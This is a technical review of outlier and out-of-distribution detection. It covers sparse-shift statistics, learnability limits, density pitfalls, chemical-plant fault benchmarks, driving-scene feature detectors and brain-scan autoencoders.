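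High dimension does not in itself make outliers harder to detect. In their tutorial *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) placed an artificial outlier 2 standard deviations from the mean in some of 100 dimensions and gave it ordinary random values in the rest, which masked it. When the outlier deviated in every dimension, it stood out more as the number of dimensions grew. The sum of squares shows the same effect. If every coordinate shifts by 2, the sum detects 28% of shifted inputs with one coordinate and 99% with ten.

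### Scores for shifts in a few coordinates

A detector can instead flag an input when its largest residual exceeds a threshold. With 100 coordinates and a false alarm rate of 1%, that threshold is 3.89 standard deviations. This test catches 55% of shifts of 4 in a single coordinate, compared with 11% for the sum of squares, but only 3.9% of shifts of 2. Most of the loss at a shift of 2 therefore comes from not knowing which coordinate to watch. If all 100 coordinates shift by 1, the largest residual catches about 18% of inputs, while the sum of squares catches nearly all of them.

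*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) derives how the two scores scale with the number of coordinates p. A shift in a single coordinate must be of order p^(1/4) for the sum of squares to detect it, and about √(2 ln p) for the largest residual to detect it. These are 10 and 4.3 standard deviations for p = 10,000, and 32 and 5.3 for p = 1,000,000. The formulas describe growth rather than exact limits. At p = 100 both give about 3, although the largest residual already does much better than the sum of squares.

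Neither score is ideal when a shift affects more than a few coordinates but still a small minority of them, in theory roughly 10 to 100 out of 10,000. Donoho and Jin (2004) use a score that compares the number of coordinates beyond each level with the number expected by chance, and takes the largest standardized excess. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, they show that, as the number of coordinates grows, this score detects the shifts whenever a test designed with full knowledge of their size and number would.

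They also describe a shift size below which every test fails, about 2.1 standard deviations when 10 of 10,000 coordinates shift. For smaller shifts, the false alarm and miss rates of any test add up to nearly 1 when p is large, about the same as guessing. These results assume independent Gaussian coordinates with a known normal distribution, though Arias-Castro and colleagues extend them to some weakly correlated designs.

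Lee and Jeon (2025), in *DOD*, report statistics that separate outliers from other points by a margin that does not vanish as the dimension grows. This does not contradict Donoho and Jin, but such outliers can't include a shift of fixed size in one unknown coordinate when the number of independent Gaussian coordinates keeps growing.

### False alarms and the smallest detectable shift

A false alarm rate of 1% is too high for most continuous monitoring. For the camera monitor that judges ten frames a second, the next table gives the size of the shift in one coordinate, in standard deviations, that the detector catches half the time.

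| False alarm rate | False alarms at ten frames a second | Test of that coordinate alone | Sum over 100 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 an hour | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 360 an hour | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.1% | 36 an hour | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.01% | 86 a day | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.00012% | 1 a day | 4.9 | 9.1 |

To raise only one false alarm a day, a detector needs a threshold near the most extreme value that chance produces among 864,000 normal frames. Donoho and Jin use the fact that the largest of n standard Gaussian values is close to √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly with n. Cutting false alarms by a factor of more than 40,000 therefore raises the smallest detectable shift only about two and a half times for a single coordinate, and less than twice for the sum. In this example, adding 99 irrelevant coordinates at a 5% false alarm rate raises the smallest detectable shift about as much as going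 from 1,800 false alarms an hour to one a day.

Even a test of only the coordinate that shifted catches 28% of shifts of 2 standard deviations at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only 0.2% of them at one false alarm a day. The Gaussian assumption also matters more at such low rates. If extreme values are more common in normal readings than in a Gaussian distribution, the threshold must be higher still. Measuring the threshold directly would take millions of normal frames.

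If the threshold is recalibrated on recent unlabelled inputs to keep it tight as the normal data drift, a slowly growing fault could raise the threshold meant to catch it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit to this approach, because unlabelled inputs do not show whether the normal inputs have drifted or OOD inputs have contaminated the data.

### Detection without knowing the alternatives

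All of these calculations require specifying the shift, which a user with only normal data can't do. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the OOD inputs, any score from which the input can't effectively be recovered has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate at every threshold for some OOD distributions.

For example, suppose each input's 100 residuals are replaced with 99 zeros and one residual whose square equals their sum of squares. The sum of squares hasn't changed, so the detector still flags exactly 1% of inputs, even though each now has one residual of about 10 standard deviations. The largest-residual test would catch them all, but it misses other shifts. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to show that several different OOD distributions can share one distribution of scores, so the score can't be used to tell which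 of them is present either.

Learning theorists have studied whether more normal data would help. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider sets of possible situations, each with one normal and one OOD distribution. They call detection learnable for a set if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, approaches the lowest error its rules allow as the data grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

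If a detector must handle every possible situation, detection is provably not learnable, except in trivial cases. A rule can avoid false alarms by accepting everything or avoid misses by flagging everything, but no rule can avoid both when the normal and OOD distributions overlap. The best compromise depends on where the OOD inputs lie and how common they are, and normal data contain no information about either. A similar result has been proved for AUROC, so leaving the threshold open doesn't avoid the problem.

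Fang and colleagues prove that, even without the overlap, detection is not learnable if the rules can accept infinitely many inputs, include at least one that flags any given input, and have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way, and it is usually finite for ordinary neural networks. With a single normal class and finitely many possible inputs, detection is learnable only if the rules include almost every conceivable one. Digital images meet the finiteness condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible CIFAR images.

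Detection is learnable for some narrower sets of distributions. When only finitely many normal distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, it is learnable exactly when each normal distribution has one rule that is nearly optimal for both kinds of error, whichever of its OOD distributions occurs. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the normal ones in content and style, but that no algorithm will work everywhere.

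Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that these results are too pessimistic for the situations people usually test. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed may depend on the situation, with no limit fixed in advance. They prove that even then, a lack of overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is learnable if the OOD inputs are always more than a known distance τ from the normal ones. It is also learnable if there is no overlap and either all the normal or all the OOD distributions have densities that satisfy a smoothness condition. If the normal data also fit within a known diameter, the amount of training data needed has a fixed limit in both cases.

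If there is a known gap τ between normal and OOD inputs, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training input and flag the rest. This misses no OOD inputs, and the false alarm rate falls towards zero as training data accumulate. However, it may need an enormous training set. If normal data fill a cube of side 1 in ten dimensions and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion training inputs. A subtle shift also breaks the assumption of a gap, because it puts OOD inputs closer than τ to normal ones or among them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because common benchmarks have convenient properties such as a gap.

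### Why a perfect density isn't enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even learning the normal distribution accurately and flagging low-density inputs may not reliably detect anomalies, because density depends on how the input is recorded. Suppose a sensor measures droplets whose diameter x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. If it instead records x³, which is proportional to volume, the density for the same droplet becomes 2/(3x).

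| Diameter | Density by diameter | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.74 |

The two records contain the same information, but small droplets look the most anomalous in one and the most normal in the other. Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any ranking. The proof assumes continuous inputs and a density that is positive throughout a convex region. Requiring the overall distribution to stay the same doesn't help, because a change of coordinates can still swap the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen anomaly.

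This applies directly to the one-class SVM in the limit that Vert and Vert studied, where it thresholds the density. Reconstruction error also depends on the coordinates, although it isn't a density. For example, recording a pressure in pascals instead of bars multiplies its squared residual by ten billion. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026), written for physicists, concludes that a detector will miss signals outside the low-density regions of the representation its user chose.

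Density models trained on CIFAR photographs often give house numbers a higher density than the photographs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models rather than to overlap between the distributions. They argue that nobody would draw a house number from the distribution of CIFAR photographs, so a perfect model would give it zero density. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes every density positive, so they doubt that the two distributions are separate. Zhang and colleagues have the better case for house numbers, since slight noise would give them only a minute density. But when a shift is subtle, the distributions do overlap, and a better density model doesn't solve the problem.

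Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing the density of normal data by an assumed density of anomalies. This ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but someone has to choose the anomaly density. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows that a detector that thresholds only the density of normal data already assumes one, the even spread of anomalies mentioned earlier.

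A score that correctly assumes the direction of a shift can detect it better than the true density of normal data. Suppose normal readings follow a standard Gaussian and a fault adds 1 to them. The normal density falls equally on both sides of zero, and scoring by it gives an AUROC of 0.64. The ratio of the faulty density to the normal density rises with the reading, and scoring by it gives 0.76. If the fault subtracts 1 instead, the normal density still gives 0.64, but the ratio designed for upward shifts gives 0.24.

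## Hidden faults in industrial process data

Researchers have tested fault detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, for about three decades. The simulation is modelled on a real Eastman Chemical Company process in which gases react to form two liquid products. Its main units are a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper. The usual data set has 52 variables: 22 continuous measurements such as pressures and temperatures, 19 chemical compositions, and 11 settings that the plant's controllers adjust. The simulator can introduce 20 or 21 programmed faults, depending on the version.

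In the most common version of the data, a detector trains on 500 normal readings. Each fault has a test run of 960 readings, taken three minutes apart. The fault starts after the first 160 readings, or eight hours, and lasts for the remaining 40 hours.

Some of the faults are drastic, such as fault 6, in which the plant loses its supply of one of the gases. Faults 3, 9 and 15 are much harder to detect. In fault 3, the temperature of another feed, D, changes suddenly, and in fault 9 it varies at random. In fault 15, the valve for the condenser's cooling water sticks. Researchers call these three faults incipient because they barely affect the measurements, although none is programmed to grow.

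*Explainability* (Agarwal, Tamer and Budman, 2021) lists the flow of feed D among its variables, but not its temperature. Faults 3 and 9 are therefore detectable only through their effects elsewhere in the plant.

### How control loops mask a fault

*Autoencoder-assisted Feature Ensemble Net for Incipient Faults* (Gao, Wang and Chen, 2024) gives feedback control as one reason small faults are hard to detect. Suppose a controller keeps a reactor at 120°C by adjusting the flow of cooling water. If a feed arrives slightly too warm, the reactor starts to heat up, and the controller increases the flow until the thermometer reads 120°C again, the same as before the fault.

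The fault leaves a lasting trace only in the cooling water flow, which might settle at 103 litres a minute instead of 100. If the flow normally varies with production by a standard deviation of 3 litres a minute, the fault shifts it by one standard deviation. Even a test of the flow alone, with a false alarm rate of 1%, would catch only 9% of the faulty readings.

An autoencoder could do better if it learned how the flow depends on the production rate. If the flow at a given rate has a standard deviation of only 0.5 litres, the extra 3 litres are six standard deviations. So even when a control loop hides a fault in the variable an operator would watch, the evidence may remain in the relation between several others.

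### Miss rates on faults 3, 9 and 15

*Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (Peng, Zhao and Hu, 2021) compared four detectors trained on the 500 normal readings: linear principal component analysis (PCA); kernel PCA, which does the same analysis in a kernel's feature space; an autoencoder; and the paper's own second-order method, an autoencoder that also receives the products of pairs of variables. All four compressed each reading to 27 numbers.

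Their anomaly score was Hotelling's T² rather than the reconstruction error. T² measures how far the 27 numbers are from their normal average, relative to how much they usually vary. They set the thresholds aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%. The table gives each detector's miss rate, with its actual false alarm rate in brackets.

| Detector | Fault 3 (feed temperature, step) | Fault 9 (feed temperature, random) | Fault 15 (sticking valve) | Fault 6 (lost feed) |
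|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | 96.63% (0.00%) | 96.25% (3.75%) | 94.25% (1.88%) | 1.00% (0.63%) |
| Kernel PCA | 97.13% (0.63%) | 97.88% (1.88%) | 94.88% (0.63%) | 0.88% (1.25%) |
| Autoencoder | 96.75% (2.50%) | 97.38% (4.38%) | 96.38% (0.63%) | 0.00% (0.00%) |
| Second-order method | 97.13% (0.00%) | 96.75% (5.63%) | 94.38% (0.00%) | 0.00% (0.63%) |

On fault 15, the autoencoder flagged 29 of the 800 faulty readings. On fault 9, it flagged 2.6% of the faulty readings and 4.4% of the normal ones, so an alarm was not evidence of a fault.

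Reconstruction error did no better. *Neural Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (Zhao, 2017), an earlier paper from the same group, found that an autoencoder's reconstruction error missed 99.9% of fault 3, 99.4% of fault 9 and 98.1% of fault 15, but only 1.1% of fault 6. T² responds to movement within the learned range and reconstruction error to distance from it, so the direction of the shift can't be the only problem. Dilution could be part of it. If a fault moved one of 27 independent Gaussian coordinates by two standard deviations, a sum of squares would catch only about 4% of the faulty readings.

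Fault 4, a step change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, is different because single readings contain enough evidence to detect it. In Zhao's test, the ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error still missed 96.3% of the faulty readings, while a related network with orthogonal decoder weights missed only 5.75%, at a false alarm rate of 0.63%. Detection also depends on chance in training. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learnable Faster Kernel-PCA for Nonlinear Fault Detection*, trained a deep autoencoder 50 times, and its reconstruction error caught 62% of fault 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

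In their results on fault 5, a similar change in the condenser's cooling water, kernel PCA detected 33% of the faulty readings by their position among the main components, but 100% by what those components left out. This pattern looks like the effect of a control loop, which could restore the main measurements but leave an unusual relation between them.

### What the kernel results suggest about one-class SVMs

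The evidence on one-class SVMs is less direct. In the tests of kernel width rules described earlier, even the best width gave SVDD an F1 of 0.18 on Tennessee Eastman data, but that score combines hard and easy faults. Agarwal and colleagues include a one-class SVM in their comparison but leave out faults 3, 9 and 15.

Kernel PCA is the closest substitute, since it can use the same Gaussian kernel. Peng and colleagues set the kernel's width parameter, c, to ten times the number of variables times their average standard deviation. For 52 rescaled variables, that is 520, or ten times the total variance. Two typical normal readings then have a similarity of about 0.82, so the kernel is very wide. This probably explains why kernel PCA did about as badly as linear PCA, and a narrower kernel might have given different results.

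A kernel that is too narrow can be worse. In Gao and colleagues' tests, kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel detected none of faults 1, 2 and 6, although linear PCA detected at least 99.9% of each. A kernel width that was far too small would explain this, because kernel PCA then maps all readings unlike the training data to the same point, which can be close to the average of the normal data. A one-class SVM with that width would instead flag nearly every reading.

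### How benchmarks leave the faults out

Many papers don't count faults 3, 9 and 15. Ren and colleagues report detection rates for these faults but exclude them from their averages. Agarwal and colleagues drop the three faults to be consistent with other papers, and Li and Shao (2021), in *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection*, call this "the common rule". Excluding the three faults makes papers easier to compare, but it also makes detectors look better. Peng and colleagues' autoencoder has an average miss rate of 42.6% over all 21 faults and 33.6% without these three.

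Peng and colleagues and Zhao report results for all the faults, but when counting which method did best, they ignore any result with a miss rate above 50%, on the grounds that random guessing would do better. This is a mistake, because random guessing with a false alarm rate of 1% misses 99% of faulty readings. A detector that missed only half of the readings from fault 15 at that false alarm rate would be a big improvement.

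Accuracy can also hide failures on the faults that remain. Li and Shao trained 18 networks on labelled data, one for each of 17 faults and one for normal operation, to classify whether a reading belonged to their class. If the classes are equally common, a network that always outputs "no" has an accuracy of 17/18, or 94.4%. After one form of compression, ten of the networks scored exactly 94.4%, including one that had scored 99.8% before. Li and Shao describe the accuracy as high, but those ten networks may have stopped detecting anything.

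### The untrained network that came eleventh

The largest comparison, *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023), has a similar problem. It tested 27 methods, most of them neural networks for time series. It calculated F1 for the faulty points instead of the normal ones, combining precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of faulty points flagged). A plain autoencoder came third overall, and an untrained autoencoder came eleventh, ahead of 16 other methods.

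The untrained network had an F1 of 0.9333, and so did seven of the trained methods. Four more were within 0.0004 of it. Such different methods would hardly agree to four digits unless they were making the same decisions, and the simplest candidate is to flag everything. If a share p of the points is faulty, flagging everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p).

A detector that flags every point would score 0.9333 if 87.5% of the points were faulty. Hartung and colleagues don't state that share. The usual test run, with 800 faulty readings out of 960, would give 0.909. They also averaged scores over different parts of the test data, which could change the figure. Flagging everything is therefore a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

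If it is right, F1 penalized sensible detectors. Suppose a detector caught every reading from 17 faults, missed faults 3, 9 and 15 completely, and raised no false alarms. Its recall would be 85% and its F1 would be 0.919, lower than the F1 for flagging everything. The best F1 in the comparison, 0.970, would also be hard to interpret, because a detector could reach it by catching 94% of faulty points with no false alarms or by catching all of them while also flagging 43% of normal points.

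PR-AUC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold, was 0.979 for the untrained network and 0.991 for the best method. An untrained network probably produces much the same output for every input, so its reconstruction error mostly measures how far a reading is from the average. That is enough to detect the drastic faults, which dominate a score that pools all 20 faults. A combination of an autoencoder and a one-class SVM ranked eighth by F1 but 26th by PR-AUC.

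Hartung and colleagues also used labelled test data, which users rarely have, to choose each method's settings. They suggest the generally high scores may be due to the use of synthetic data, and expect detection to be considerably harder in real plants.

### Evidence that the faults can be detected

Li and Shao cite earlier researchers who concluded that the data don't contain enough information to detect the three faults. Later results contradict this. In *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism for Fault Detection*, Labbaf-Khaniki, Manthouri and Ajami (2024) trained a transformer (a neural network that processes whole sequences) on labelled examples of normal operation and 20 faults. It correctly identified 92% of fault 3, 78% of fault 9 and 89% of fault 15.

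It also labelled 25% of the normal data as faulty, a far higher false alarm rate than the other detectors had. When Labbaf-Khaniki and colleagues removed the three faults from the task, that share fell to 8%, so most of the confusion was between these faults and normal operation. Their average false alarm rate of 0.3% doesn't contradict this, because it measures how often the network wrongly names any one particular class, whereas a plant operator would care how often normal data is labelled faulty. Still, labelling 25% of the data as faulty at random would catch only a quarter of the faulty data, so the faults must leave some trace.

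The network had two advantages over the earlier detectors. It learned from labels which differences mattered, and it took sequences as input, so it could follow changes over time. Sequences should help most with faults 9 and 15. In fault 9, a temperature varies randomly but passes through many ordinary values, and in fault 15, a valve sticks and then jumps, though each position may be normal on its own.

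Gao and colleagues found that a detector can work without labels if it considers enough readings at once. They first give each reading seven scores from simple detectors, including PCA. They then calculate how widely the scores of the last 150 readings spread along their main directions. An autoencoder compresses the results, and a second stage repeats the process on that output. All the training data are normal. The table gives the share of readings that each version flagged.

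| Detector | Fault 3 | Fault 9 | Fault 15 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA | 5.70% | 7.70% | 3.05% | 1.70% |
| Seven scores, no windows | 4.55% | 8.35% | 1.55% | 1.05% |
| One window stage | 98.60% | 98.70% | 80.05% | 0.20% |
| Two window stages | 97.55% | 97.55% | 96.05% | 0.95% |

The windows account for most of the improvement. An older version that used PCA instead of the autoencoder still caught 91.5% of fault 3, 94.3% of fault 9 and 80.8% of fault 15. Cumulative-sum tests also combine evidence from many readings.

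Using a window of past readings delays detection. At one reading every three minutes, a window of 150 readings covers seven and a half hours, and two stages cover almost 15 hours. The full detector missed 79 of the 2,000 faulty readings in fault 15. If those were the first 79, the alarm came about four hours after the valve began to stick.

The percentages also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Gao and colleagues tested one long run per fault, and neighboring windows share nearly all their readings, so the thousands of correct alarms are far from independent. A test on many separate runs would give a better estimate of how often the method fails and how long it takes to raise an alarm.

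Their data also came from a different simulation run, with 4,000 training readings instead of 500, and the same fault number can be easy to detect in one data set and hard to detect in another. Linear PCA caught 11% of fault 19 in Peng and colleagues' test but 99.9% in Gao and colleagues'. It caught 28% of fault 5 in Peng's test but only 3% in Gao's. Differences in the controllers or the noise might explain this. Faults 3, 9 and 15 were hard for linear PCA to detect in both tests.

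### A leak and a faulty sensor in a three-tank system

A smaller system makes it easier to see how a control loop hides a fault. In *Control theoretically explainable application of autoencoder methods to fault detection*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2022) simulated three connected water tanks, with controllers regulating the levels in two. The faults included a 10% leak in the first tank and a 5% error in the second tank's level sensor.

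The controller compensates for the leak by pumping in more water. When the sensor is faulty, the controller holds the water at the wrong level. If the sensor reads 5% too high and the target is 40 cm, the controller lets the water fall to 38.1 cm, where the sensor reads 40. Someone who watched only the sensor would think nothing had changed.

Li and colleagues trained a standard autoencoder on normal operation and evaluated it over windows of 100 seconds. They report a miss rate of 41%, a false alarm rate of 5% and an accuracy of 54%. Half of each test run was faulty, so the accuracy would be 77% if the miss rate were a share of the faulty readings and the false alarm rate a share of the normal ones. The reported 54% fits if both rates are shares of all the readings. In that case, the autoencoder missed about 82% of the faulty readings and flagged about 10% of the normal ones.

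They trained a second autoencoder with two extra penalties. One applies when reconstructing a reconstruction changes it again, and the other when an input and its reconstruction have different bottleneck values. After the same correction, this network missed about 7% of the faulty readings at about the same false alarm rate, so the readings contained evidence of the faults despite the controllers. The standard autoencoder had the lower reconstruction error in training but was the worse detector, the same pattern as in the top quark data.

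## Subtle shifts in images and driving scenes

A chemical plant's sensors produce a few dozen measurements at a time, but a full-size Cityscapes street scene has more than six million pixel values. Comparing two scenes pixel by pixel works badly, because nearly every pixel changes when the car carrying the camera moves forward a metre, even if nothing that matters has changed. A detector can instead fit a boundary to features, the numbers that a trained neural network computes from an image. It can also use an autoencoder to reconstruct the image and measure the pixel error.

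### Boundaries around pretrained features

Keser and colleagues took features from large vision networks that other groups had trained, and left those networks unchanged. These included CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and Grounding DINO, which learned to find objects from a written description. The results below are for the RN50x64 version of CLIP, which turns each image into 1,024 numbers, and the SwinB version of Grounding DINO, which produces 768.

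To the features of normal scenes they fitted one-class SVMs and several alternatives. A Gaussian mixture describes the density of the features as a sum of Gaussians, each with its own centre and its own spread in every direction. A normalizing flow is a neural network that transforms the features in invertible steps until the normal ones follow a standard Gaussian. Each step splits the feature vector into two parts, leaves x₁ as it is, and replaces x₂ with

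y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s and t are small networks. Subtracting t(x₁) and dividing by exp(s(x₁)) undoes the step. The density of an input is the Gaussian density at its transformed position, multiplied by the factor by which the steps stretch or shrink the space around it. Because s and t can vary from place to place, a flow can fit a curved, uneven region that a kernel with a single width would fit poorly.

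The table gives each detector's FPR95, the percentage of shifted scenes it missed at a false alarm rate of 5%. The real obstacles are objects such as lost cargo on German roads. The inserted objects are new items that a generative model painted into Cityscapes scenes. The last two rows use clear-weather scenes from another collection, ACDC, as the normal data.

| Shift | CLIP: one-class SVM | CLIP: mixture | CLIP: flow | Grounding DINO: one-class SVM | Grounding DINO: mixture | Grounding DINO: flow |
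|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles | 24 | 23 | 37 | 54 | 32 | 16 |
| Inserted objects | 54 | 53 | 43 | 85 | 58 | 2 |
| Light simulated fog | 79 | 76 | 67 | 86 | 79 | 36 |
| Heavy simulated fog | 32 | 26 | 21 | 32 | 17 | 0 |
| Simulated raindrops on the lens | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Real fog | 6 | 6 | 4 | 50 | 16 | 8 |
| Real wet roads | 14 | 26 | 22 | 67 | 60 | 35 |

The effect of a shift's size on detection is clearest with simulated fog, because nothing else in the scene changes. With CLIP features, the one-class SVM missed 32% of heavily fogged scenes and 79% of lightly fogged ones. Even the best detector in the table missed more than a third of the lightly fogged scenes. Images of Indian roads are a much larger shift, since the streets, vehicles and weather all differ from those in German cities, and both the mixture and the flow on CLIP features caught every one of these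 scenes.

Some of these misses don't show up in AUROC. On CLIP features, the one-class SVM had an AUROC of 0.94 for real obstacles and 0.93 for inserted objects, yet it missed more than twice as many inserted objects as real obstacles.

### Features or boundary?

The inserted objects are the best evidence that the boundary matters. On Grounding DINO features, the one-class SVM had an AUROC of 0.58, little better than guessing, while the flow reached 0.99 on the same features. The one-class SVM therefore missed many of the objects even though the features contained almost all the information needed to recognize them.

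Part of the reason may be how Keser and colleagues built these features. They joined the outputs of three network layers, and if one layer's values vary much more than the others', a kernel with a single width responds mostly to that layer. The tuning may also have hurt performance. They tried Gaussian, linear and polynomial kernels with several settings and kept the combination that gave the training scenes the highest average normality score. That rule doesn't reward a tight boundary, and it compares scores from different kernels even though they are on different scales. But poor tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the Gaussian mixture also scored only 0.76.

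With CLIP features, the choice of boundary mattered much less. All the methods had AUROCs of 0.93 or 0.94 on the inserted objects, and the one-class SVM missed fewer real obstacles and wet roads than the flow, even though the flow is a more flexible density model.

Changing the features can matter just as much as changing the boundary. The one-class SVM missed 14% of wet-road scenes with CLIP features and 67% with Grounding DINO features. With features from a third network, a version of DINO, its AUROC for raindrops on the lens was 0.40, so it tended to rate the spattered images as more normal than the clean ones. The same raindrops were almost trivial to detect with CLIP features.

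Features that suit one kind of shift can be worse for another. Keser and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on CLIP's captioned images and the other on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A Gaussian mixture fitted to CLIP's features missed 36% of the real obstacles, compared with 62% for ImageNet's features. In heavy fog the order reversed, and the miss rates were 47% for CLIP and 28% for ImageNet. Captions usually mention objects and rarely mention haze, so training on them may have taught this CLIP network to ignore haze.

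Keser and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Cityscapes and fitted the same detectors to the values in their bottlenecks, which ranged in width from 128 to 1,024. Their table appears to swap the one-class SVM and Gaussian mixture columns, but both detectors did badly, missing 74% to 88% of the real obstacles and 86% to 90% of the scenes with raindrops. The flow missed at least 81% of the scenes with raindrops. The best autoencoder result came from measuring how similar a scene's features were to the average, which still missed 56% of the obstacles.

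These tests used the bottleneck values, so they don't measure how well the reconstruction error would have done. They show that learning to reproduce street scenes produces poor features for recognizing a crate on the road or water on the lens. Training rewards the network for reproducing large areas of road, sky and building accurately, and a crate covers few pixels. The autoencoders were also trained on far fewer images than CLIP was.

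Several choices make the best results in the table look easier to achieve than they are. Keser and colleagues tried 19 versions of the pretrained networks and featured the ones that did best on the OOD scenes. The two object tests may also measure something other than objects, because painting an item into a scene can leave traces elsewhere in the image, and the real obstacles come from separate drives. Suspiciously, the flow on Grounding DINO features missed 16% of real obstacles but only 2% of painted ones.

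In a last experiment, Keser and colleagues tested whether the scores are related to errors. They ran a network that labels every pixel on the Indian scenes, then kept only the quarter of scenes that the flow rated most normal. The average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The score is therefore related to errors, but a gain of about six points hardly justifies discarding three quarters of the images, and most of the error remained.

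### Why pixel error follows brightness

An autoencoder's reconstruction error weights every pixel equally. Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs a brain scan and, as intended, replaces an abnormal patch with healthy tissue. The patch then adds to the total squared error its area times the square of the difference in brightness between it and the healthy tissue.

With brightness running from 0 to 1, a faint patch with a radius of 20 pixels and a contrast of 0.05 adds about 3.1 to the total squared error, as does a bright spot with a radius of 2 pixels and a contrast of 0.5. If the network's errors are typically 0.05 per pixel, their squares add up to 164 over a 256 × 256 scan. Either anomaly raises that total by only about 2%, which the usual variation between healthy scans would easily hide.

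A map of the errors reveals the bright spot that their sum hides, because the errors there are ten times the usual size. The faint patch still doesn't show up, because its errors are no larger than those in healthy tissue.

Reconstruction error is also uneven across normal images. Autoencoders tend to blur, which causes the largest errors at edges. Where tissue of brightness 0.2 meets tissue of brightness 0.6, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel produces an error of about 0.12 beside the edge. Any threshold low enough to catch a patch with a contrast of 0.05 will therefore also flag the edge.

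Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, measured how blur in an autoencoder's reconstructions affects the detection of anomalies of different brightness. They took brain scans of healthy young adults, with an average brightness of 0.446, and pasted a uniform disc with a 20-pixel radius into each one. They then simulated a best-case autoencoder that always removed the disc and whose only fault was some blur. Even slight blur caused a steep drop in detection for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6. Brighter discs were easier to find because few healthy pixels are that bright.

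The next experiment varied the texture inside the disc. Randomly shuffling the pixels there destroys all the anatomy but preserves the average brightness. The shuffled disc was about as hard to find as a uniform disc of average brightness, and stretched or squeezed tissue was even harder to detect. The texture of an anomaly therefore contributed almost nothing to its detection, while edges and fine detail in the healthy tissue produced errors that hid the anomaly.

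Detection got worse when Meissen and colleagues replaced the simulation with trained networks. Networks with wider bottlenecks did slightly better when they were given the healthy scan to reconstruct, which guaranteed that the disc was removed. They did worse when they were given the scan with the disc, because they copied it. The most accurate network, which stores the image as two grids of codes, had the largest drop in detection performance. In general, the networks that reconstructed healthy scans best were the worst at finding anomalies, as in the top quark experiments.

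These results raise doubts about earlier successes, many of which involved a type of scan on which lesions show up bright. In 2021, Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert had found that on such scans they could beat most trained methods without a network, by adjusting the contrast and using each pixel's brightness as its anomaly score.

### Miss rates for real abnormalities

Artificial discs let researchers vary one property at a time, but they are not real diseases. In *Generalizing Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2023) tested autoencoders on 171 abnormalities that experts had marked with boxes on brain scans. Many abnormalities are not especially bright on this type of scan. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the pixels in healthy scans, and counted an abnormality as found if the detector flagged at least a tenth of its box.

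| Detector | Abnormalities missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 150 | 88% |
| Variational autoencoder | 92 | 54% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 81 | 47% |
| Reversed autoencoder | 24 | 14% |

A variational autoencoder also pushes its bottleneck values towards a standard Gaussian. A denoising autoencoder learns to remove noise added to its input. The team's own method, the reversed autoencoder, trains its encoder to distinguish real scans from generated ones and to give each scan and its reconstruction similar internal features.

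The denoising autoencoder missed 69% of enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. An enlarged ventricle is abnormal in size but normal in brightness, so a network that copies it produces no reconstruction error. The reversed autoencoder detected all of the enlarged ventricles. Most of the anomalies it missed were small. It missed 12 of 44 changes left by treatment (27%) and 5 of 22 lesions (23%).

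Low contrast also made anomalies harder to detect. Edema, a swelling, differs only faintly in brightness from healthy tissue. The reversed autoencoder missed 7 of 18 edema cases, but only 2 when Bercea and colleagues first spread out the brightness values of the scan and its reconstruction, which enlarges faint differences.

Most of the improvement came from changing the score rather than the network. Using plain pixel differences, the reversed autoencoder found 105 abnormalities. Spreading out the brightness values and weighting the errors by differences in a pretrained network's features raised that to 147. With the new score but without the new encoder training, the count was 128. As with street scenes, the pretrained features revealed what pixel differences missed, even though the pretrained network had learned from natural photographs and the inputs were brain scans.

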